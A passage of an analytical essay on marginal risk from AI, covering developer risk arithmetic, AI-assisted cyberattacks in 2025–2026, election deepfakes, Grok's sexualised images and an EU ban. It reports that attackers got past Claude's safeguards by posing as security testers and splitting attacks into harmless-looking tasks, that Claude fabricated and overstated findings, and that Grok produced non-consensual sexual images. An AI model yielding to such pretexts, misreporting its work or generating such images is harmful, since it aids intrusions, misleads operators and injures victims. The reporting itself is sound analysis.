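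Critics object that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering other people. They also argue that one company's share of the total risk can't be very small, because there are at most about ten leading AI developers. If the industry had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an equal share for each of ten companies would be about 1%, and few people would let a factory with that risk open in their town.

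One reply is that the risks don't simply add up, because a catastrophe that one company causes may leave nothing for the others to destroy. This is correct, but it makes marginal risk seem a stranger guide to what is acceptable. Two imaginary industries, one careful and one reckless, illustrate this. In both, each developer independently has some chance of causing the same catastrophe.

| | Chance per developer | Total with nine developers | Total with ten | Added by the tenth |
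|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful industry | 1% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| Reckless industry | 50% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

The tenth developer in the reckless industry is fifty times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the tenth in the careful one, yet adds only about a ninth as much risk. Marginal risk is smallest when a catastrophe is already almost certain without the additional developer. If real developers use similar methods and would fail for similar reasons, the tenth adds even less.

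The figure of 0.1 percentage points is still the right answer to how much the risk would fall if this one company stayed out. But each of the ten companies can make the same argument, and the chance of a catastrophe is 99.9% because all ten went ahead. If they all agreed to stop, it would fall to zero, which a calculation about a single company doesn't show.

The calculation also assumes that this company's choice won't affect what the other companies do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company that relaxes its safeguards can then cause more harm than its own model does, because it gives the next company a reason to relax its safeguards too.

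A company's influence on others can also reduce risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, was founded on the idea that responsible practices spread when other companies have to compete for the same staff and customers. His baseline is a world without Anthropic, and he thinks the company can make the overall risk lower than it would be in that world, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. People who make this argument claim to reduce risk rather than add only a little, which is harder to check because nobody can observe the industry as it would have been without them.

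On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. If competitors carry on as before, the pause may reduce the total risk only slightly. If some of them follow, or if the pause helps bring about the legislation that Amodei proposes, it could reduce the risk by much more than Anthropic's own share of it.

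## AI-assisted cyberattacks, 2025–2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to do most of the work in a series of break-ins. Several security experts responded with versions of the cron-job objection. Within a year, such attacks were common enough to test the experts' claims.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025 the company noticed the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

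A human operator chose each target. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the target's systems, tested them, and searched the stolen data for anything valuable. The operators got around Claude's training by telling it they worked for security firms testing a client's defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. If every four hours of work needed ten minutes of review, one person could supervise about two dozen operations at once.

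Almost all the tools were standard security programs that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers. The code the group wrote itself mainly connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic wrote that the operation relied on combining such tools rather than on technical innovation, which conceded much of the cron-job objection in advance.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

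### "Existing frameworks and scripting"

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses, that help other companies recognise the same attackers). Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with partners. This may have helped the partners, but Beaumont still could not check Anthropic's account.

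Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, came closer to the cron-job objection. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she called the campaign advanced automation more than true autonomy and said "similar efficiencies could be achieved with existing frameworks and scripting". But she warned that AI-driven automation could change the threat faster than defences could adapt.

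MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, later matched the campaign to about two dozen of them. This supports the critics only moderately, because the entries are broad. The one for automated data collection would cover both a cron job that copies a folder every night and a model that reads through a company's databases and picks out what a spy would want.

Nobody had tested whether scripts could have done as well. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Klein, whose company made the model, estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. CyberScoop also quotes him as saying that people built the framework, the software that passed tasks and results between Claude and the other tools, and that building it was the hardest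 part.

If Klein is right, the objection was fairly strong for this group, since a government can afford to hire ten hackers. A lone criminal who couldn't afford them might have gained much more from the same system, but in 2025 he would have had to build the framework first.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, accepted that the tools were old but thought it mattered that an AI agent had replaced the person who would normally operate them and carried out the attack much faster. He said "there's nothing new to defend against here", but defenders had much less time to notice the attack and stop it.

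Suppose a company's alarm detects every intruder, but someone reads the alerts only at nine each morning. An intruder who breaks in at midnight and needs three days to find the customer database will be caught, but an AI agent that finds it in four hours will be gone five hours before anyone looks. Beaumont would be right that a detection exists, since the alarm works equally well in both cases.

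### Could small models do what Mythos did?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested it. Anthropic gave the model a whole program and asked it to find a security flaw. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies then examined the files, starting with the most likely.

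One of the programs was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine remotely, and they produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

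Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws, replied that much cheaper models could do much of this. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open, on a serious flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD. All eight recognised it. The news site The Decoder covered his results under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

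But Fort gave his models only the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and explained where its input came from, so they didn't have to search FreeBSD for it. The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, and only one of the eight models fully explained it, even with a hint to consider the kind of arithmetic that causes the problem. Fort acknowledged in his article that he was not testing whether a model could search a whole program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security specialist with a background in penetration testing, quotes the hint and argues that people often cited Fort as if he had tested this.

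A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the flaw after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort tested six models on the repaired function, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Such false alarms matter much more when nobody has already found the right function. If a program has 50,000 functions and a model wrongly reports a flaw in one out of ten, somebody has to check about 5,000 false alarms to find the real flaw.

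### Whole files and whole programs

Other researchers made the task harder by giving the models a whole file. Even a whole file is a large hint, since the kernel, the core of the FreeBSD operating system, has about 35,000 files.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws by simply asking each to find the vulnerability in the file. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, each model divided the file into sections and examined them separately. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos. In Fort's follow-up article, *System Over Model*, a cheap model wrote a briefing on each file, looked for flaws, and then reviewed its own findings several times.

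| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, original test | The flawed function, with an explanation | All 8 models recognised the FreeBSD flaw |
| Semgrep | The whole file | None of 5 models correctly found either flaw in 8 attempts each |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in sections the model chose | 2 of 2 models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and 1 found the OpenBSD flaw every time |
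| David and Gervais | The whole file | 6 of 54 attempts found the intended flaw |
| Fort, follow-up test | The whole file, with a briefing written by a model | 13 of 18 attempts found the FreeBSD flaw |

The open model Kimi K2 shows how much the hint was worth. It recognised the FreeBSD flaw whenever Fort showed it the function, but David and Gervais gave it the relevant files three times and it never found the flaw. (Their result for Claude is harder to interpret, because they call the model Opus 4.7 but the identifier in their methods belongs to a version from May 2025.)

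The software around the model also affects what it finds. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts, but found it in all three of Vidoc's, where it worked through the file in sections. This supports Fort's main argument, that a well-designed system can make up for a weaker model. But somebody has to design that system, just as the hackers of 2025 had to build their framework, so a cheap model alone doesn't make the task easy.

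Fort then spent ten hours searching the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines of code, with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model that was OpenAI's cheapest at the time. This and all his other experiments that weekend cost under $100 in total. The model reported hundreds of possible flaws, and Fort used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 reported with the most confidence. Several were real and previously unknown, and the FreeBSD developer who maintains the affected code confirmed one of them.

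A cheap model can find real flaws in a large program without being told where to look. It is less clear whether it would have found the flaw Anthropic showcased. The model recognised that flaw in two of three attempts when Fort ran it on the right file. But Fort examined only 30 or 40 of the hundreds of candidates from the full search, so the flaw would also have had to rank among those.

Later tests gave the sceptics some support. In June, *Code-Augur* (2026) reported that an open model inside a purpose-built system had found a flaw first reported by Mythos, in a little over two hours and for $1.39. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th out of 17 at finding one common type of flaw, behind an open model that cost $4.29 a run. But Semgrep notes that it graded Mythos by a different method and that Mythos had been set up to look for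 many types of flaw at once.

The results from real projects are mixed too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos found one security flaw and about twenty other bugs in curl, with hardly any false alarms. Earlier AI tools had led to more repairs, but he points out that they had easier bugs to find. Mythos found many more security flaws in Firefox. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that it found 271 of the 423 that Firefox fixed in April.

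Mythos reported 23,019 possible flaws across 281 open-source projects. By late May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91% of those, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Only 97 repairs had reached the projects by then, so checking and repairing flaws was already the bottleneck.

### Finding a flaw and using it

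The replications mostly tested whether models could find flaws, but Anthropic's greatest concern was Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic had given Mythos and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the same Firefox flaws and several hundred attempts to build a working attack from them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos 181 times.

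None of the replications in the table had a model build a working attack. Fort asked his models to describe how one might be done, and some gave sensible answers, but he said clearly that this did not show they could carry it out. Anyone who concluded from his results that Mythos added nothing was therefore mistaking one part of the task for the whole.

The companies involved had commercial interests at stake. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security tools that compete with or complement the models, and Anthropic sells the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that Bruce Schneier, who called Mythos marketing hype and cited AISLE's research as his main evidence, apparently advises AISLE.

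The sceptics' baseline already included the small open models, so even a perfect replication would have shown only that restricting access to Mythos was pointless, not that AI added no risk.

### The autumn of 2026

For most of 2026, the evidence supported people who doubted that AI would lead to more attacks. Software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts still hadn't seen such a rise.

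Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the post at length. The attackers were using frameworks that security testers had built to check their clients' defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most popular of these frameworks.

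The NCSC agreed with the critics of 2025 about the techniques. It had not seen attackers exploit any "new or novel" weaknesses, and wrote that a typical attacker could already get everything their tools provided. But it wrote that the frameworks provided "an uplift in capability". They worked faster than a human attacker, searched more thoroughly, learned from their failures immediately, and cost little to run on many targets. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

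Ready-made frameworks may explain much of the difference between 2025 and 2026. Building one had been the hardest part of the espionage campaign and had required skilled people. By autumn 2026 an attacker could download one, which largely removed the obstacle that had prevented lone criminals from carrying out this kind of attack.

Beginning on September 25 of that year, a hacker had AI agents try to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and did no further work himself. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents got into about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or about $50 for each successful break-in.

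The agents succeeded in about 8% of these attempts. Claude had also failed most of the time in 2025, but the espionage group had attacked about 30 organisations and had people checking each stage. The hacker could have used the same old techniques by hand, but he is unlikely to have tried them on 1,200 websites, which would take a person more than four years even at one working day per website.

### The Japanese figures

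The numbers in the table come from Japan, where companies have to report certain leaks of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The table is based on the Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting more than 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
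| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

Daily reports of personal data leaks in Japan rose about fivefold between September and the first sixteen days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the entire previous fiscal year, so those sixteen days produced two thirds as many. Large leaks per day also rose about fivefold, which suggests that companies had not merely started to report trivial incidents.

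The figures are preliminary, leave out finance and telecommunications, and count reports rather than attacks. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same break-in, so one attack on a contractor with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. For double counting to explain the whole increase, the average break-in would have to produce five times as many reports as in September. A few attacks on large contractors could raise the average that much, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such attacks did become more common.

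The regulator's summary doesn't mention AI. On October 22, News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentioned the "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI and quoted experts who blamed the spread of the damage on slow decisions inside Japanese organisations. Two weeks later, *Double Trouble* (2026) described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, which may be correct but can't be confirmed from the regulator's figures.

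### How much of this was AI?

Sean Lawson, who has studied how Americans argue about cybersecurity, criticised this kind of reporting in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026). His main target was a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, which listed AI agents getting into American bank accounts, the attacks in Japan, deepfakes, and an attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. Lawson argued that listing such different events together made them look like a single large threat from AI.

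Lawson's best example was the refrigerator attack. Marcus had written that AI agents "may have" helped with it, but experts consulted by Politico thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices that should never have been connected to the internet. The Associated Press wrote that it was unclear whether AI was involved, then quoted a professor on how AI was increasing the number of attacks. Lawson complained that readers would conclude AI was involved, although nobody had shown that it was.

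Lawson is right about the refrigerators, and his criticism also applies to anyone who attributes the whole increase in Japan to AI. October had 830 reports, about 670 more than September's rate would have produced. The figures would be the same whether AI caused all of these additional reports or none of them.

His criticism is weaker against the NCSC, which published its finding a month after he wrote. The agency based the finding on reported incidents in which attackers used the frameworks, rather than inferring AI's involvement from a rise in the total. An incident handler helped write it. In the case of the 1,200 websites, researchers knew which models the hacker had used and roughly what he had paid.

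An attack that used AI did not necessarily happen because of AI. Politico noted that most hackers now use AI models for speed, as most people with a computer do. If every burglar carried a smartphone, every burglary would involve one, but taking the phones away would not end burglary. To estimate how many attacks AI added, we need to know how many would have happened without it. For the 1,200 websites, the answer is probably very few. Nobody has made this estimate for the autumn as a whole, so we know that AI added attacks but not what share of the increase it caused.

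### Three claims to separate

The claim that AI-assisted attacks use no new techniques was correct about the 2025 campaign. The NCSC found it still correct about the weaknesses attackers were exploiting a year later, but that may change. On December 1 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaws.

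*Existing defences still work.* The NCSC also supported this, writing that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and came to no harm only because nobody was looking. The agency gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. Deleting the key still removes the risk completely, but only if the company does it before an agent finds the key. The advice after the December test was to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

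The claim that AI added no risk was wrong by the autumn of 2026. The NCSC reported in a single post that it had found more attacks but no new weaknesses, so the risk had risen without new techniques. Mitchell had seen in 2025 why this might happen, since a faster attack leaves less time to respond. Beaumont had criticised Anthropic's evidence but never claimed that AI would add no risk.

Someone who drew that conclusion in November 2025 would have seemed right for almost a year. The techniques did not change much in that time, so an engineer who asked only whether they were new would have had no reason to change his mind. But the frameworks became easy to get, and the models became cheaper and better.

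## Where the limit lies elsewhere: fake images and biology

The cron-job objection is most persuasive when the step that the new system makes easier was not the bottleneck. In the invented fraud example, the number of bank accounts limited the fraud, so extra attempts made little difference.

People have said "Photoshop could already do that" about AI-generated fakes meant to sway elections and about AI-generated sexual pictures of real people. This was true in both cases, but it was a good guide to what would happen with elections and a very bad one for sexual pictures.

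### Fake images in elections

When image generators and chatbots became popular, many commentators predicted a flood of political lies. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, thought these fears were overblown. They considered the predictions that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized.

They argued that a larger supply of misinformation would matter little, because supply didn't limit how much of it people read. False stories were already free and easy to find, yet the average internet user read very few. A small group of very active users read most of them, and that group already had plenty to read. People also wouldn't have more time to read just because there were more stories.

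They answered the concern about quality by pointing out that Photoshop had let people make convincing fake images for decades, and that those who spread false stories often hadn't bothered to. They added that AI could also make reliable news more appealing. Since people read far more reliable news than misinformation, the gain in appeal for misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times as large to outweigh the gain for reliable news.

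An invented example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose people read 98 reliable articles for every 2 misleading ones. If AI makes the reliable articles 10% more appealing, people read about 10 more of them. For the misleading articles to gain as many reads, their appeal would have to rise by 490%, which is 49 times the increase for the reliable ones. But this calculation covers only the balance between the two, and a false story that starts a riot does the same damage however many reliable articles people read that week.

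AI doesn't make it cheaper to deliver personalized messages, and earlier research mostly found that targeted political advertising had small effects. Simon, Altay and Mercier warned that their evidence came mainly from wealthy democracies and that the effects might be worse elsewhere.

The 2024 elections tested these arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had led the work on marginal risk in open models, and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in those elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters.

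For the other 39, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, all 39 together would have cost $11,700, which many individual campaigns could afford. (Four of the 39 were financial scams, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a different problem.)

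Cruder methods were also more common. Somebody slowed a speech by Kamala Harris so she seemed to slur her words. Somebody else cut the word "not" out of a video of the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. According to one American count that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

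### The $1 phone call

The best-known fake of 2024 was a recorded phone call to New Hampshire voters that January, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording and said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

If a human impersonator would have charged $300, AI made the recording 300 times cheaper. GPS cut the cost of following a car for a month by a comparable factor, 770. But cost had kept the police from following many people, whereas a $300 fee had deterred hardly anyone who wanted to fake a call from the president. The penalties were a much greater obstacle. The consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and the law on such calls applies equally to human impersonators. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated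 it.

This evidence has some weaknesses. *WIRED* could collect only the fakes that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention another list with 133 entries. The cost of copying one fake is also a poor guide to the cost of a campaign that wants a different one for each of a thousand towns, which would be $300,000 by hand and perhaps $1,000 with AI. Fakes could also do harm without changing votes. PolitiFact quotes a researcher who thought that deepfakes had been fairly effective at stirring up hostility between the parties, though it also quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive the spread of two of the main false stories before the American vote, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

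Image and video generators have improved greatly since 2024. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. A candidate with such a large lead could lose many votes to a fake and still win, so her victory is weak evidence of what the same video could do the night before a close election. As Tadepalli observed, the strong effects measured in persuasion experiments had still not appeared outside them by 2026.

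*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the usual explanation that quality, cost and distribution limit the use of deepfakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and others who make such material tend to use AI openly, or to promote a candidate instead of attacking one, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It adds that social context largely determines whether something catches on. Cheaper images don't remove these limits either, so the objection holds on this account too. But concern for reputation would not restrain an anonymous foreign agency, which has no reputation to lose.

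### Grok

Fake sexual images had a different limit, which was skill. For years, anyone who wanted to make a convincing one of a real person had to be good with an image editor or a face-swapping program. Later, "nudify" websites required only a photograph and a payment.

Even then, somebody had to take four steps, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026): find a tool, upload a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere else. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let its chatbot, Grok, edit images on the social network X. A user could now do all this in one step, by replying to a woman's photograph with a one-sentence request. Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation, where she and everyone else could see it.

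On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok then posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. Their totals came from a company that collects posts on X. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. To make this estimate, they had one AI model look for women in 525,000 of the images and another judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

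The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, used a random sample of 20,000 images instead. Its AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok had made 4.6 million images in eleven days, so the same proportion implies about three million sexualised images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 among the 4.6 million.

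A third group, AI Forensics, published a separate estimate, based on over 20,000 images, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
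| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The shares differ largely because the groups counted different things. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing (0.53 × 0.81). This is close to the 41% that the newspaper found independently.

None of these figures counts victims. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves, and one person can appear in many images. But even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a woman who had not agreed to it, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. Conger and colleagues compare this with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

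The fourteenfold rise in images depended on both how easy Grok was to use and how many people knew about it. Grok could already edit pictures in the nine days before Musk's post, but the rise came after millions of people heard about it on December 31. People had known about Photoshop, which is harder to use, for decades without a similar rise.

### After the restrictions

On January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's own app and website could still produce them in private.

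To measure what remained, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of these as sexual requests about a real person that Grok had carried out, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so these may have been consensual. Without them, the share is 2.94%.

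The Center counted any sexualised image, but Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people, so we can't conclude that the share fell from 65% to 3%.

Their figures on users are more informative about the bottleneck. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, most of whom appeared only once, while nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases. Those nine were persistent enough that they might well have used other tools, but it seems less likely that hundreds of people would each have learned to use an image editor to make a single picture.

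Easier tools also seem to have changed who the victims are. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 24,105 fake sexual images and videos collected from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. In 55.8% of them the victim was not a celebrity, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues attribute much of the change to falling technical barriers. Older programs needed many pictures of the victim, which are much easier to find for an actress than for a classmate, while newer ones can work from a single photograph.

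Part of the difference comes from where the researchers looked, though. The earlier studies examined Mr. Deepfakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets, whereas 4chan has no such rule. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much the victims have changed, although ordinary people are clearly a large share of them now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

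### Why Photoshop was a good answer only once

Both replies compared AI with the same program, so the difference has to come from the people using it and from how the pictures do harm.

People who try to sway an election usually have money, helpers and weeks to prepare, so a few hundred dollars or an afternoon of editing is a small part of what they put in. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a colleague may be acting on impulse, and an afternoon of editing is enough to put him off. The effort Photoshop required protected a lot of people, just as the cost of five cars and five agents once protected most people from the police.

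The two kinds of fake also need very different audiences. To change an election result, a fake picture has to reach and persuade thousands of voters, most of whom already have firm opinions. A fake sexual picture can ruin a girl's life at school if thirty classmates see it, even if they all know it is fake. A correction, which is a fair remedy for a political lie, therefore does little for her.

Grok both made the image and published it to an audience on X, so the argument about elections, that AI makes fakes easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to reach people, could not apply. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

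Victims also had few defences. In an earlier audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, X removed no sexual images within three weeks of reports that they had been posted without consent, but quickly removed such images after copyright complaints.

Some people who made the Photoshop argument about elections saw in advance that the bottleneck they had examined in politics would not be the same everywhere. Simon, Altay and Mercier named non-consensual pornography as a problem that excessive worry about misinformation might overshadow. Kapoor and Narayanan also singled it out as a real danger of AI.

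The objection is stronger in Grok's case if the baseline is nudify websites, which were already easy to use, rather than Photoshop. Ten of the most popular had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Some of Grok's users would presumably have used one of them instead. But those websites don't publish their pictures under the victim's own post, and they are themselves part of the risk AI added beyond Photoshop.

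### A ban that depends on effort

On December 2, 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that make such images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added one to a package of amendments in their negotiating positions of spring 2026, a few months after the events on X, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

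The AI Act ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly agreed. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

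The ban covers a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks adequate safeguards against them.

The law therefore distinguishes between tools by how much work the user has to do, a difference that "Photoshop could already do that" leaves out. Someone with enough skill can probably turn almost any open image model into a nudifier, but the provider isn't responsible under this rule if that takes significant technical work. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, had warned during the negotiations that holding providers liable for every conceivable misuse would cause serious problems, and that a ban should not cover legitimate image editing.

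Many of the images from January might still be legal under the ban. The Center counted pictures of women in bikinis as sexualised in its estimate, but such pictures don't obviously show intimate parts or sexually explicit activities.

It is too early to know whether the ban will work. NewsIreland.EU reports that nine of the ten leading nudify websites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, and that the tenth was subject to Estonian law. Fontana and colleagues mention a study of three forums that found a new American law had not reduced this kind of activity. A ban can still help if it makes the remaining sites harder to find, because needing even a little effort put many people off before.

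### "Nature already does this"

Biologists had a similar argument in the 1970s, about whether a new technique did anything that nature didn't already do. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed they could cut DNA from different sources with an enzyme, join the pieces in a test tube, and put the result into a bacterium, which then copied it. The joined DNA became known as recombinant DNA. Some scientists worried that a bacterium with foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. Researchers agreed in 1974 to hold off on certain experiments, and discussed precautions at Asilomar in California in 1975. From 1976, those funded by the National Institutes of Health had to follow its rules. In 1977, Congress was considering bills to extend such rules to everyone, including companies.

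Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at Caltech, feared that scientists were crossing a barrier that evolution had kept between bacteria and higher organisms. Defenders of the research replied that there was no such barrier. The microbiologist Bernard Davis pointed out that bacteria in the human gut live among the remains of dead human cells, so they must sometimes have taken up human DNA. If this had been happening for millions of years, laboratories were adding nothing new.

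Chang and Cohen tested part of this claim in 1977. They put mouse DNA into living *E. coli* that produced the cutting enzyme, and found that the bacteria could join pieces of it to their own small rings of DNA inside the cell. They concluded that the recombinant molecules made in laboratories were simply selected examples of something that also happens naturally.

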